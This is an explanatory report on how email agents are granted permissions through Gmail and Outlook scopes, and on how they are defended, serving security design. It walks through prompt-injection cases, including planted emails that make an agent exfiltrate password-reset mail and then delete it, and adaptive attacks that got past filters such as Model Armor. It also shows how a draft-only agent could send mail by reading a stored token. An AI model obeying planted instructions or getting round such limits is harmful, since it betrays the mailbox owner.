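# Permission tiers for AI agents that handle email

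## What can an agent do with a mailbox, and why separate those powers?

An email agent is a language model that works on a person's mailbox by calling tools, which are software functions that search for messages, fetch them, write drafts, move mail or send it. Developers usually sort these actions into tiers, according to whether the agent may take them freely, only after a person approves, or not at all. Reading might fall in one tier and sending in another. Mail providers, assistant makers and security researchers have drawn the lines between tiers in different places.

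### From a request to a tool call

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a text file. The agent searches the email, retrieves the messages and writes the file to disk. The model reaches the mailbox only through other software. It writes a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, ordinary software sends the request to the mail provider, and the reply comes back to the model as more text, which it uses to choose its next step.

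Google runs an MCP server for Gmail, a program that offers tools to an agent through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Google's *New* (2026), a notice to developers, the company opened its server for Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail, to public preview on 1 May 2026. The setup guide, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, suggests testing the server by asking what Ariel said in her last email about the marketing plan. The agent calls `search_threads` to find mail from Ariel, calls `get_thread` to fetch the latest conversation, and writes a summary. A second test asks for an email that approves the plan. The agent calls `create_draft`, which takes recipient addresses, a subject and a body and returns the ID of the new draft, according to Google's *MCP Reference*. The message stays in the drafts folder until the user opens Gmail and sends it.

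Google's guide lists nine tools, none of which sends or deletes mail. Whoever built the server chose this limit, which Gmail itself does not impose. Workato's *Gmail MCP server*, from another software company, also sends messages and retrieves attachments. A community-written server listed in the Glama directory has further tools that create and delete mail filters. Agents connected to the same mailbox can therefore have quite different powers.

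### How a person grants access

An app needs the user's authorization before it can use a mailbox. Google handles this with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an app access an account without learning its password. The app requests one or more scopes, which are named permissions that each cover a set of operations. The user signs in and sees a consent screen, where, according to Google's *How user authorization works*, they approve each scope individually. If the user grants at least one, Google issues an access token, a credential the app attaches to every later request, along with a list of the scopes the token carries. The token permits only the operations those scopes cover, so a token issued for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts.

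Access tokens expire, but an app with a refresh token can get new ones, so a grant can last long after the user has forgotten the consent screen. Google advises developers to ask for a scope only when a feature needs it. In its example, an app requests calendar access only when the user presses "Add to Calendar."

An agent is limited by its access token, which determines what the mail provider will let the app do, and by its list of tools, which determines what the model can request. Neither limit depends on the current task. The user approves a kind of action once, usually before stating any task, and every later request to fetch a message carries the same valid token, whether the request results from the user's instructions, a mistake by the model or text in a stranger's email.

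### The actions, one by one

The table splits mailbox access into ten actions. "Reveals data" covers disclosure to the agent as well as to other people, because the agent may later repeat anything it reads.

| Action | Reveals data? | Changes the mailbox? | Reaches other people? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read metadata (sender, recipients, subject, date) | Yes: who writes to whom, when and about what | No | No | No; the agent has seen it |
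| Read bodies | Yes: the full text, including codes and links | No | No | No; the agent has seen it |
| Classify (judge a message urgent, junk and so on) | Nothing beyond what the agent has read | Not until the agent acts on the verdict | No | Yes |
| Label or archive | No | Yes: mail moves or leaves the inbox view | No | Yes, if someone notices |
| Draft | Only to those who can open the drafts folder | Yes: adds a draft | Not until someone sends it | Yes |
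| Send | Yes, to every recipient | Yes: adds a sent message | Yes | No, once it has arrived |
| Delete | No | Yes | No | From the trash, yes; after permanent deletion, no |
| Open attachments | Yes: the contents of the file | No | No | No; the agent has seen it |
| Release attachments (pass a file out of the mailbox) | Yes, to whoever receives the file | Not necessarily | Yes, if it goes to a person or a shared folder | No, once someone has a copy |
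| Change settings (filters, forwarding) | Yes, if a rule forwards mail | Yes, and also for mail that has yet to arrive | Yes, if a rule forwards mail | The rule, yes; mail already forwarded, no |

Some of these entries cover a wide range of actions. Deletion, for example, can mean moving a message to the trash or removing it permanently. Google's *Method* page for permanently deleting a Gmail message states that the operation can't be undone and recommends using the trash instead. A person can put back a label, but according to Google's *gmail v1.users.messages* documentation, a single request can change the labels on up to 1,000 messages, and reversing that requires knowing which messages were changed.

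An action can also rate high in one column and low in another. Reading leaves the mailbox unchanged, but a disclosure can't be undone, whereas archiving changes the mailbox in a way the user can reverse by moving the message back. Ranking the ten actions from weak to strong therefore gives a different order depending on which column is used.

### Least privilege

The usual reason for separating powers is the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should hold only the access its job requires. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, apply it to each step of a task. In their example, an agent works out a total with a calculator and then emails the result. They argue that the software should make the email tool unavailable during the first step, so that nothing the agent encounters while calculating can cause it to send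 a message. They also add a more lasting limit, a role that determines which class of actions an agent may ever take. Permission tiers are mostly limits of this second kind.

Agents fit the principle badly. Christodorescu and colleagues compare them with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. But the permissions an agent needs depend on requests the user has not yet made. To post a comment on one entry in a project tracker, it needs only that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, it needs different permissions. Wiping the agent's working memory before giving it new permissions is secure but discards useful context. Keeping the memory means choosing the new permissions while text from strangers is still in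 it.

A permission tier has to cover every task the user may want from the agent, so it grants more access than almost any single task needs.

### Why a mailbox is a hard case

Unlike most stores of private data, an inbox accepts text from anyone who has its address, and that text sits beside bank statements, medical letters and contracts.

Access to a mailbox can also give access to other accounts. When someone forgets a password, the website typically emails them a link or code, and anyone who can read that message can set a new password. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Using passwords infographic* warns that a criminal with access to a person's email could use it to get into all their other accounts. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Use a strong and separate password for your email* gives the same warning and adds that the intruder could get the victim's banking details and trick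 other people by writing to them in the victim's name.

Both centres are concerned with human thieves. They recommend a second check at login, but this does little to limit an agent, because the user has already signed in on its behalf and it holds a token. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, applies the argument to agents and puts email first among the permissions to be careful with, because of password resets. He has products to sell and names no particular case. The mechanism he describes is real, but an agent needs more than read access to exploit it. Someone must request the reset, for which an email address is often enough, and then the agent must either open the link itself or get the link or code to a person who will use it.

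### Prompt injection

An agent might leak a reset code by mistake. More worryingly, somebody might make it do so through prompt injection, which is text in an email, file or web page that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it.

Suppose a café's newsletter includes a line asking any AI system that summarises it to mention the soup of the day first. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent begins with the soup. This is harmless, but the user didn't ask for it, and the person who wrote that line has no authority over the agent.

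Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes prompt injection to the way language models take in text. A model receives the user's request and the email's content as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to misbehave.

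One reason not to train or program agents to ignore all instructions in what they read is that they need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is outside text that is supposed to change the agent's behaviour, and that an agent which finds one project entry depending on another may properly decide to summarise both. An attack differs from these cases in who wrote the instruction and how far it shifts the task. Software today has trouble establishing who wrote an instruction.

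Filters have not closed the gap either. Google tells developers to screen prompts and responses when they use its Gmail server, and offers its own filter, Model Armor, to do this. Model Armor was one of 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking that Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve co-authors attacked in October 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that a fixed set of attacks never got past it, while automated attacks that adjusted after each failure succeeded 90% of the time. Most of the 12 defences did as badly or worse. Google may have improved the filter in the year since, but the results show that stopping fixed attacks is weak evidence that a filter will stop adaptive ones. Google also advises developers to avoid having the agent process mail from unverified sources, which rules out much of what arrives in an ordinary inbox.

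### Which powers are dangerous together

If nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore a planted instruction, we have to ask what the agent can do when it obeys one. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch private information and send it to the attacker, a theft known as exfiltration.

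Permission to read email gives an agent the first two elements, access to private data and exposure to strangers' messages, because a mailbox contains both. The third, a way to send data out, doesn't require permission to send email. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including by loading an image, and even a link that the user later clicks. Vendors usually fixed the cases he had collected by blocking the route out.

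*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, applies the trifecta to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device with full system privileges. It concludes that when all three conditions are present, injection turns from a content problem into an authorization bypass. The attacker doesn't need a password or a stolen token, because the attack uses permissions the user has already granted.

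The trifecta covers theft only. An agent that an attacker induces to delete a year of mail has leaked nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes in that kind of damage as well. It names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of them. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously, and a person or an equally reliable check has to supervise it. This rule is modeled on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, under which browser programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

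Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that an attacker tries to turn against its owner with a spam message. Removing A means the bot reads only mail from trusted senders. Removing B means it runs without access to sensitive data, for example in a test environment. Restricting C means it sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For a real inbox, restricting C is the practical choice, because an assistant that ignores unknown senders would miss mail from a new client or about a hospital appointment, and one that can't read private mail can't manage the inbox. This is why so much of the design effort goes into drafts, sending and approval.

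Willison praised the rule but soon found a weakness in it. Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", and he objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even when no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that do not matter to its user. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

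On Ayzenberg's reading, an agent that reads incoming mail and archives some of it unasked has all three properties, just like one that sends mail, because a person's live mailbox is surely a sensitive system and archiving a message changes its state. The rule does not distinguish between a label the user can restore and a message that is permanently lost. The last column of the table shows that difference. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

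The permission tiers can't be ranked simply by risk, with reading at the bottom and sending near the top. An agent that turns dictation into email and sends it, but never sees the inbox, can't be reached by a planted message. An agent that can read mail and open web pages, but can't send email, has the whole trifecta: it sees private data, takes in untrusted content, and can pass data to outsiders through web requests.

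The power to delete email reveals nothing by itself, but combined with the power to forward email, it can hide a theft. In an illustration of Willison's, a stranger's message gets an assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails and then delete them, which hides the theft from the owner, the only person who could have stopped it.

Some designers therefore write rules about combinations of permissions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a sample company's policy forbids any agent from combining database access with external email or web requests. If the rest of the system would grant both, the policy removes the external channel.

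Such a rule works only where somebody can see the full set of permissions, and often nobody does when users combine tools themselves. Willison complains that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to mix tools from different makers. A user may connect Google's Gmail server, which has nine tools and no way to send, alongside a web browser from another company. Neither maker has built the combination that puts the mailbox at risk.

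## Do mail providers' permissions match these tiers?

Mail providers' permissions only partly match these tiers. Gmail and Outlook both let a user allow an app to read mail without sending it, or to send mail without reading it. They differ on the actions between reading and sending. A Gmail app that can write drafts can also send them. Outlook separates drafting from sending, but an Outlook app that can write drafts can also delete mail.

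### What each permission covers

Google lists Gmail's scopes with a line on what each allows, and its developer help page, *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, explains what some of them don't allow. Microsoft publishes a similar reference for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Outlook mail and other Microsoft 365 data. The table matches both companies' permissions to the mailbox actions. It has no column for classifying, because an agent that can read a message needs no further permission to classify it.

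| Permission | Read headers | Read bodies and attachments | Label or archive | Draft | Send | Delete | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: `gmail.metadata` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.readonly` | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | View only |
| Gmail: `gmail.labels` | No | No | Edits the list of labels only | No | No | No | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Drafts only | No | Yes | Yes | Drafts only | No |
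| Gmail: `gmail.send` | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash | No |
| Gmail: `gmail.settings.basic` | No | No | No | No | No | No | Filters and basic settings |
| Gmail: `gmail.settings.sharing` | No | No | No | No | No | No | Forwarding, aliases, who may manage the mailbox |
| Gmail: full access (`mail.google.com`) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently | No |
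| Graph: `Mail.ReadBasic` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Graph: `Mail.Read` | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Graph: `Mail.ReadWrite` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Graph: `Mail.Send` | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Graph: `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Both companies separate the reading tier most cleanly. Each has one permission for headers alone and another for whole messages, but neither has one for attachments alone.

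Tidying is harder to separate from sending in Gmail. The `gmail.labels` scope covers only the labels themselves, so an app can use it to create a label called "Invoices" but not to put that label on a message. Applying a label requires `gmail.modify`, as does archiving, which in Gmail means removing the inbox label. Because `gmail.modify` also allows sending, an agent whose only job is to file newsletters has permission to email anyone in the user's name.

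Gmail restricts access to some settings more tightly than Graph does. Google reserves `gmail.settings.sharing` for organisations that use Workspace, and an app can get it only through an account that an administrator has set up, so a person with an ordinary Gmail address can't grant it to an agent. In Graph, a single permission covers mailbox settings, and a user can grant it without an administrator. Microsoft notes that this permission doesn't include sending mail, but that would not prevent a leak if an agent could create a forwarding rule, which passes on future messages without any request to send.

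`Mail.ReadWrite` has also let an app alter the subject, body or recipients of a message that has already arrived, which few users would expect. Microsoft's documentation describes these properties as editable only in drafts, but its servers have not enforced this. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that they will from 31 December 2026. An app will then need a stronger permission, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, to make these changes, and an administrator must approve it. Until then, an agent meant only to tidy and draft could in principle change the account number in a supplier's old email.

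### Drafting without sending

Draft-only access is popular for email agents, but no general Gmail scope enforces it. According to Google's documentation, an app with `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or full access can send existing drafts, and all three also permit sending new messages. An app with only `gmail.send` can send a new message but not an existing draft.

Gmail also has a compose scope for add-ons, which are apps that run inside Gmail. This scope works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, and it too allows sending. Google's *Gmail API release notes*, which run from July 2013 to May 2026, announce no draft-only scope.

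They contain one possible exception. According to a note from March 2015, an app that inserts a message into a mailbox can give it the draft label. Google has a separate scope for inserting mail, `gmail.insert`, which does not permit sending. If Gmail treats the inserted message as an ordinary draft, an app with only this scope could write drafts but not send them. However, Google presents the scope as a way to add mail to a mailbox, and an app with it could also insert messages the user never received.

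Scope names mislead even people who write documentation. A setup guide from the software company Verdent describes `gmail.compose` as permission to create and send drafts, then a few lines later recommends it for creating drafts without sending. Google's help page advises apps that only send mail to use `gmail.send`, but recommends `gmail.compose` for them in one line.

Graph's permissions match the tiers better on this point. Microsoft's reference states that `Mail.ReadWrite` "does not include permission to send mail", and it repeats this for the version that covers shared mailboxes. *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, a page on an independent site that catalogues Graph permissions, reports that the new permission for altering received messages also excludes sending. If an Outlook agent holds only `Mail.ReadWrite`, Microsoft's servers will refuse its attempts to send mail.

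Neither Google nor Microsoft offers a permission that covers only writing drafts. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an agent write drafts but not send them, and it also lets the agent read and delete anything in the user's mailbox. An agent with only Google's `gmail.compose` can write drafts and can't see the inbox, but it can also send email.

### What a mail password allows

Some agents connect through IMAP, an older protocol for reading and organising mail on a server, and SMTP, the protocol for sending it. A user can often set this up by giving the agent a password, which carries no scopes. The agent can then use IMAP to save drafts and to read, move and delete whatever the user could, and use SMTP to send mail as the user.

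Microsoft describes its IMAP permission as the same access to mailboxes that the signed-in user has. Google accepts only the full-access scope for IMAP and SMTP, so an app that uses IMAP only to check for new messages also has permission to send mail and permanently delete it. Google tells developers to switch from IMAP to the Gmail API unless their app permanently deletes mail, and it considers requesting full access only to send mail by SMTP a violation of its policy.

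IMAP has no command for sending, so an agent confined to it could save drafts but not send them. However, the same password often works for SMTP, which does send mail. Anyone who connects an agent this way has to enforce the limits somewhere else.

### One person's mailbox or everyone's

The permissions described so far apply to one user who signs in and consents. Microsoft calls this delegated access, where the app acts on the user's behalf and can reach only what the user can reach. With application access, the app signs in as itself, with no user present.

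Microsoft uses the name `Mail.Read` for two permissions. The delegated one lets an app read the signed-in user's mailbox, and the application one lets it read every mailbox in the organisation. By default, users can grant the delegated permission themselves, but the application permission always needs an administrator's approval. `Mail.Send` is divided in the same way, and Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that the application permission lets an app send mail as any user in the organisation. Google's counterpart is a service account with domain-wide delegation, which lets an app act as any user in an organisation once an administrator has authorised it.

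For an agent, the choice between delegated and application access can matter more than the choice between reading and sending. If a message in one employee's inbox misleads an agent with delegated access, the agent can expose what that employee can see. An agent with application access to the whole organisation could also search the chief executive's mail.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail system, lets administrators limit an application's access to chosen mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, an administrator defines a group of mailboxes by a shared property or a unit of the organisation, then registers the application with Exchange and assigns it a role, such as reading mail, for that group only. This method replaces an older one, which Microsoft's *Limiting application permissions to specific Exchange Online mailboxes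 using Application Access Policies* now labels a legacy feature.

An administrator can easily cancel the limit by accident, because an application's Exchange permissions are added to those it has in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. If an application can already read all mail through Entra and the administrator assigns it a reading role in Exchange for ten mailboxes, it can still read every mailbox. To limit it to those ten, the administrator also has to remove the Entra grant. Microsoft's command for testing whether an application can reach a given mailbox doesn't check Entra grants, so it can report a mailbox as out of scope even when the application can read it.

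Changes also take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach an application, and the delay can be longest for an application in active use. An administrator who notices an agent misbehaving can't rely on this control to stop it at once. Even a correct setup limits only which mailboxes the agent can access, so an agent with the sending role can write to anyone from those mailboxes.

### Why Google ranks reading above sending

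Google sorts its scopes into three classes, and a developer has to do more to obtain each.

- Non-sensitive scopes, which include `gmail.labels`, need only basic verification of the app.
- Sensitive scopes, which include `gmail.send`, need additional verification, in which the developer explains why the app requires them.
- Restricted scopes need a stricter verification, and the developer must also meet a set of security requirements called the Cloud Application Security Assessment.

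An app that stores restricted data on servers, or transmits it, must go through a security assessment. According to its policy for Workspace developers, Google may also require periodic reassessment by an outside firm, depending on the service and the number of users. Developers with restricted scopes must encrypt the data and tokens and protect against prompt injection, using Model Armor or an alternative. For both restricted and sensitive scopes, developers may not sell the data, use it for advertising or train general AI models on it, and their staff may read it only in a few listed cases.

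Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists eight Gmail scopes, including `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.metadata` but not `gmail.send`. A developer who wants to see only subject lines and addresses therefore faces a stricter review than one who wants to send mail in the user's name.

The ranking makes sense if the main worry is what an app's developer might do with private mail. A company that can read a million mailboxes can copy them, lose them in a breach or mine them for advertising, while one that can only send learns nothing from them. The ranking also suits a send-only agent, which can't read messages that an attacker plants in the mailbox.

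Google's classes work less well for an agent that both reads and sends mail. Google grades each scope separately, and an app with `gmail.readonly` is already in the highest class, so adding `gmail.send` does not move it up. But the addition completes Willison's trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

Microsoft's consent rules imply a different order. Under delegated access, a user can grant permission to read, write or send mail without an administrator's approval. Microsoft requires that approval for altering messages that have already arrived, which places altering them above sending new mail.

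### Five places to enforce a limit

Since permissions don't line up with the tiers, developers enforce part of the limit elsewhere. There are five places to do it.

The token is the strongest place to set a limit. The provider checks it on every request, so the limit holds even when the model has been fooled and all other software has failed. It doesn't help if the token's scope is too broad, as with `gmail.compose`, or if the agent has a second credential, such as a mail password saved on the same computer.

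A tool server can limit an agent by leaving out a tool. *Expand Gmail capabilities with new tools and service account authentication*, from the agent framework Agno, describes settings that let a developer choose which Gmail tools to include or exclude. But this limit applies only to that server. It fails if the agent can run its own code and find the access token, if the user connects another server that can send, or if an update adds the missing tool.

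The provider or an organisation's administrator can also apply a policy on top of the token, such as Exchange's mailbox limits or data loss prevention rules on outgoing mail. Google has begun to apply rules specifically to agents. According to its guide to the Workspace MCP servers, developers must mark any client that works through a user's consent as one for an AI-powered agent, and the servers reject requests from clients without the mark. Policies can fail when they are misconfigured, as with the overlapping grants in Exchange. Someone also has to write them, and a personal account has no administrator to do so.

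The fourth is the client, the app in which the user talks to the agent. It can show an approval prompt before a tool runs. Google's policy lists having users confirm each tool use as an example of what developers should do. The prompt doesn't protect users who approve without reading or have switched prompts off, and it can't stop an action that bypasses the client.

The weakest place to set a limit is in an instruction to the model, such as "never send anything without asking me." No software checks that the model obeys, so a message planted by an attacker or a simple mistake can cause it to break the instruction. Instructions are still useful because they can express limits that no provider's scopes can, such as not discussing the user's divorce with anyone at work. Researchers have built systems that try to enforce such rules in software.

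### A draft-only agent that could send

Suppose Maya wants an agent to draft replies that she will check and send herself. She connects it to Google's Gmail MCP server. Google's setup guide tells developers to request two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. As of August 2026, the server had no tool for sending email. Maya thinks of the agent as draft-only, and in daily use it behaves that way.

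Then a stranger's message leads the agent to try to email one of Maya's contracts to an outside address. Maya has told the agent not to send anything, but the model may follow the stranger instead. This server has no tool for sending email, so the most the agent can do through it is save a draft addressed to the stranger, which Maya may notice before she sends it.

Her token would not have stopped it. Google's servers accept a request to send a draft from any app whose token includes `gmail.compose`, and hers does. The agent is draft-only because of a list of tools, and several ordinary changes could undo that:

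- Maya gives the agent access to her computer's command line. If the client keeps its token in a file there, the agent can read the file and ask Gmail directly to send the draft.
- Google adds a sending tool to the server. Maya's token already covers sending, so the new tool would not need a new consent screen.
- Maya connects a second mail server that can send, because she wants a feature that Google's lacks.

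Maya might catch the second and third of these if the client shows an approval prompt and she reads it. She would catch the first only if the client also shows one before running commands.

If Maya used Outlook and granted only `Mail.ReadWrite`, she would be safer from the first two. The token would not permit sending, regardless of who presented it or which tools the server offered. The agent could still send mail through a second server that had its own permission to send. `Mail.ReadWrite` would also let the agent delete any of her mail, whereas `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` together would let it delete only drafts.

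A developer who wants a firmer limit in Gmail has two options. The first is to request only `gmail.readonly` and show the proposed reply in the chat window. The token then can't send or save anything, but Maya has to copy every reply into Gmail herself. The second is to keep the `gmail.compose` token on a separate server that the agent can't inspect, and have that server accept only requests to create drafts. Replies would still appear in Maya's drafts folder, but she would have to trust the people who run the server, and she would still be approving a scope that Google accurately describes as "Manage drafts and send emails."

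## What do today's email assistants allow by default?

During 2026, some email assistants that could previously only read mail and write drafts gained the ability to send it. In August, Anthropic added sending to the Gmail connector for its assistant, Claude, and Google added it to Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated workflows. The main limit on sending is now an approval prompt, and products differ in which messages need approval and who can turn the prompt off.

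By default, Claude's connector reads mail without asking and needs approval for writes, which include sending. The user can remove that requirement, which lets Claude send mail that nobody has checked. Press reports disagree on which Claude plans can send. Users on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans can also connect Claude to Gmail through Google's own Gmail MCP server, according to Google's setup guide. Two people who use Claude with Gmail may therefore have given it different powers.

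The table below compares Google's products. A dash means that the row's sources don't cover that point. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot also handle email, with their own defaults.

| Product and date | Read | Label or archive | Draft | Send | Delete | Attachments | Default approval | Administrator control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Inbox in Gmail, May 2026 | Yes | Marks a topic's mail as read when the user clicks | Yes | — | — | Links to related Docs, Sheets and Slides files | User reviews the draft | Can switch off Gemini's data sources or restrict them with DLP rules |
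| Agent in the Gemini app, undated | Yes | — | Yes, without asking | — | — | Reads PDF files | High-impact actions, even after "Always allow" | — |
| Workspace Studio flows, August 2026 | As the flow requires | — | Yes | Yes | — | — | External sharing, if the administrator requires it | Block types of step, suspend flows, withdraw scopes, set DLP rules |
| Gmail MCP server in preview, June to September 2026 | Yes | Yes, with a further scope | Yes | No | No tool, but can apply the trash label | Can't add files to drafts | — | — |
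| Workspace MCP servers and command-line tool, November 2026 | Yes | — | Yes | With approval, at least for external mail | — | — | Sensitive actions | Set approval rules and DLP rules, audit agents, revoke access |

### Gemini in Gmail

Gemini, Google's assistant, is built into Gmail, so many people have it without connecting an agent. TechRadar's *Google is making your AI inbox even smarter* describes AI Inbox, a view that picks out urgent messages and tasks and drafts replies for the user to review. In May 2026 Google offered it to subscribers on its AI Ultra plan and, as a preview, to one business edition. Google extended some other Gemini features in Gmail from selected editions to all Workspace users aged 18 or over in November, according to Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's notices.

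In an organisation, the administrator largely decides what Gemini may read. Help Net Security's *Google's Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) reports that Gemini's Workspace data sources are on by default and that administrators can switch them off. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which block or flag what the organisation has marked as sensitive, also limit what Gemini can access.

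The Gemini app can also carry out longer tasks. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a user who asks why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini reads past billing emails, opens the utility's website, works out that a heat pump has been running at peak rates, and may draft a message to the company on its own.

Before Gemini changes anything on a website or in a connected tool, a separate component called the Action Safety Agent compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the proposed action. Google designed this component to stop and ask the user if the action would have real-world impact, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool. With Claude's connector, a standing permission can remove every prompt.

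The weakness of this arrangement is that the component has to determine which actions are high-impact. Google doesn't list them in its description, and it's unclear whether an ordinary email to a friend would qualify. That matters because TechRadar reported in May that Gemini Spark, a personal agent Google had just announced, would be able to send emails.

Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or pass information to. These rules address the web requests that Willison counts as a way to leak data. Before launch, Google's testers planted instructions in emails, documents and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak data or bypass its approval prompts. Google gives no success rates for these tests, so its defences are hard to compare with anyone else's.

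### Workspace Studio adds sending

Google's Workspace Studio lets people build flows, which are automated sequences of steps such as summarising each customer enquiry and preparing a reply. When Studio launched, a flow could draft an email but not send one. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), published by Google on 17 August, announced steps that affect other people, including sending email, along with controls for administrators.

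An administrator can make users confirm any step that shares data outside the organisation. The flow's owner then has to authorise the step in Studio, according to Google's account of Studio's defences. The owner of a flow that answers customers would approve each reply, but this setting doesn't require approval for emails to colleagues. Google describes the confirmation as something administrators can enforce, so it may not already be on in an organisation that allows sending.

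Other controls limit the flow itself. A new flow gets only the privileges it needs to run, whereas earlier flows had all of their owner's privileges. Administrators can disable a type of step, suspend every flow, or withdraw a single scope from one flow. They can also set DLP rules that block a flow or send its output for review, depending on where the data came from and who could see the result. Google includes these rules only in certain editions, mostly the more expensive ones, so a small business on a Business plan can let flows send mail but can't use DLP rules to check them.

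The reduced privileges apply only to flows created after the change. Google plans to support existing flows later, but for now older flows, which staff may have forgotten, have broader access than new ones. Similarly, the audit log entry for a sent email identifies the flow and its owner only if the flow is new.

In November Google added a setting called Collaboration steps, which controls whether flows can share information with other people or modify shared resources. Releasebot's copy of the notice lists sending emails as an example. An administrator should therefore be able to return Studio to only drafting emails by turning the setting off, without relying on anyone to read approval prompts.

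### Google's Gmail MCP server in preview

The Gmail MCP server that Google opened to developers in May 2026 could write drafts but had no tool to send them. In June, Google's reference listed ten tools for searching and reading conversations, creating and listing drafts, and managing labels. None deleted mail, but the labelling tools accepted Gmail's built-in labels, including those for the inbox, spam and trash, as well as the user's own.

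Labels determine where Gmail shows a message, so the ability to change them gave the server more power than is apparent from its list of tools. An agent could archive a conversation by removing the inbox label, or put it in the trash by adding the trash label. According to Google's reference, labeling a conversation also affects messages that arrive in it later. If an agent wrongly put a conversation with a client in the trash, the client's next reply might go there too.

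An agent set up exactly as Google recommends probably couldn't change a message's labels, because neither of the two scopes in the setup guide permits it. A developer who wants the labelling tools to work would have to add `gmail.modify`.

In September, Google's *MCP Tools Reference* still stated that the server's drafting tool couldn't create drafts with attachments. An agent could draft a reply to Maya's client, but Maya would have to attach the contract herself.

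The Gmail server was only one of several, though. In its May announcement, Google described a Google Chat server that could send replies and a Google Drive server that could manage file permissions. If a user connected all three, a planted email could lead the agent to copy private mail into a chat message, even though the agent had no tool for sending email. Someone who wants a draft-only agent therefore has to check the other servers too.

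### The rules of November 2026

On 24 November Google made its Workspace MCP servers generally available, along with a command-line tool for agents that run on a user's own computer. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reported that the rollout to all Workspace customers and developers would take about two weeks.

Google had published an early version of the command-line tool in March as an unsupported sample. According to Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents*, that version covered nearly all of Workspace and had no fixed set of commands. It built its commands from Google's current list of functions each time it ran, so anything Google added became available without an update. If the finished tool works the same way, users have to rely on the token's scopes and the approval prompt to keep an agent from sending email, because they can't count on the send command being missing.

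It is less clear whether the Gmail MCP server can now send mail. The day before the release, Google's setup guide listed the same two scopes as before, and its only example of writing an email was a draft. Press accounts include sending among the actions that need approval, which implies that agents have some approved way to send mail, but the accounts don't specify whether that is through the server, the command-line tool or both.

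The reason for the new rules also applies to other mail providers. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as saying its older interfaces were built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent." An agent still presents a valid token when it follows a stranger's instruction, so Google now adds further checks before allowing an action.

#### Separate identities for agents

Google requires a mark on an agent's client ID, the identifier an app connects with. The mark lets administrators and users tell agents from conventional apps. If an app has both an agent and ordinary features, Google tells its developer to create a second client ID for the agent. An administrator can then block the agent without disabling the rest of the app.

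Service accounts with domain-wide delegation, which can act as any user in an organisation, are an exception. Developers can't give them the agent mark, so the servers accept them without it and rely on the limits the administrator has set. The servers still require approval for sensitive actions, but Google's guide doesn't explain who should give it when an agent using such an account runs overnight with no user present.

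#### Which emails need approval

Accounts of Google's approval rule conflict. Mynavi News reports that Google asks for approval when an outside company's agent sends email beyond the organisation, under a policy that the administrator sets. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* lists sending email in general among the actions that need approval, and says the MCP servers and command-line tool enforce the prompt themselves. Both reports say the rule also covers bulk edits and changes to file sharing.

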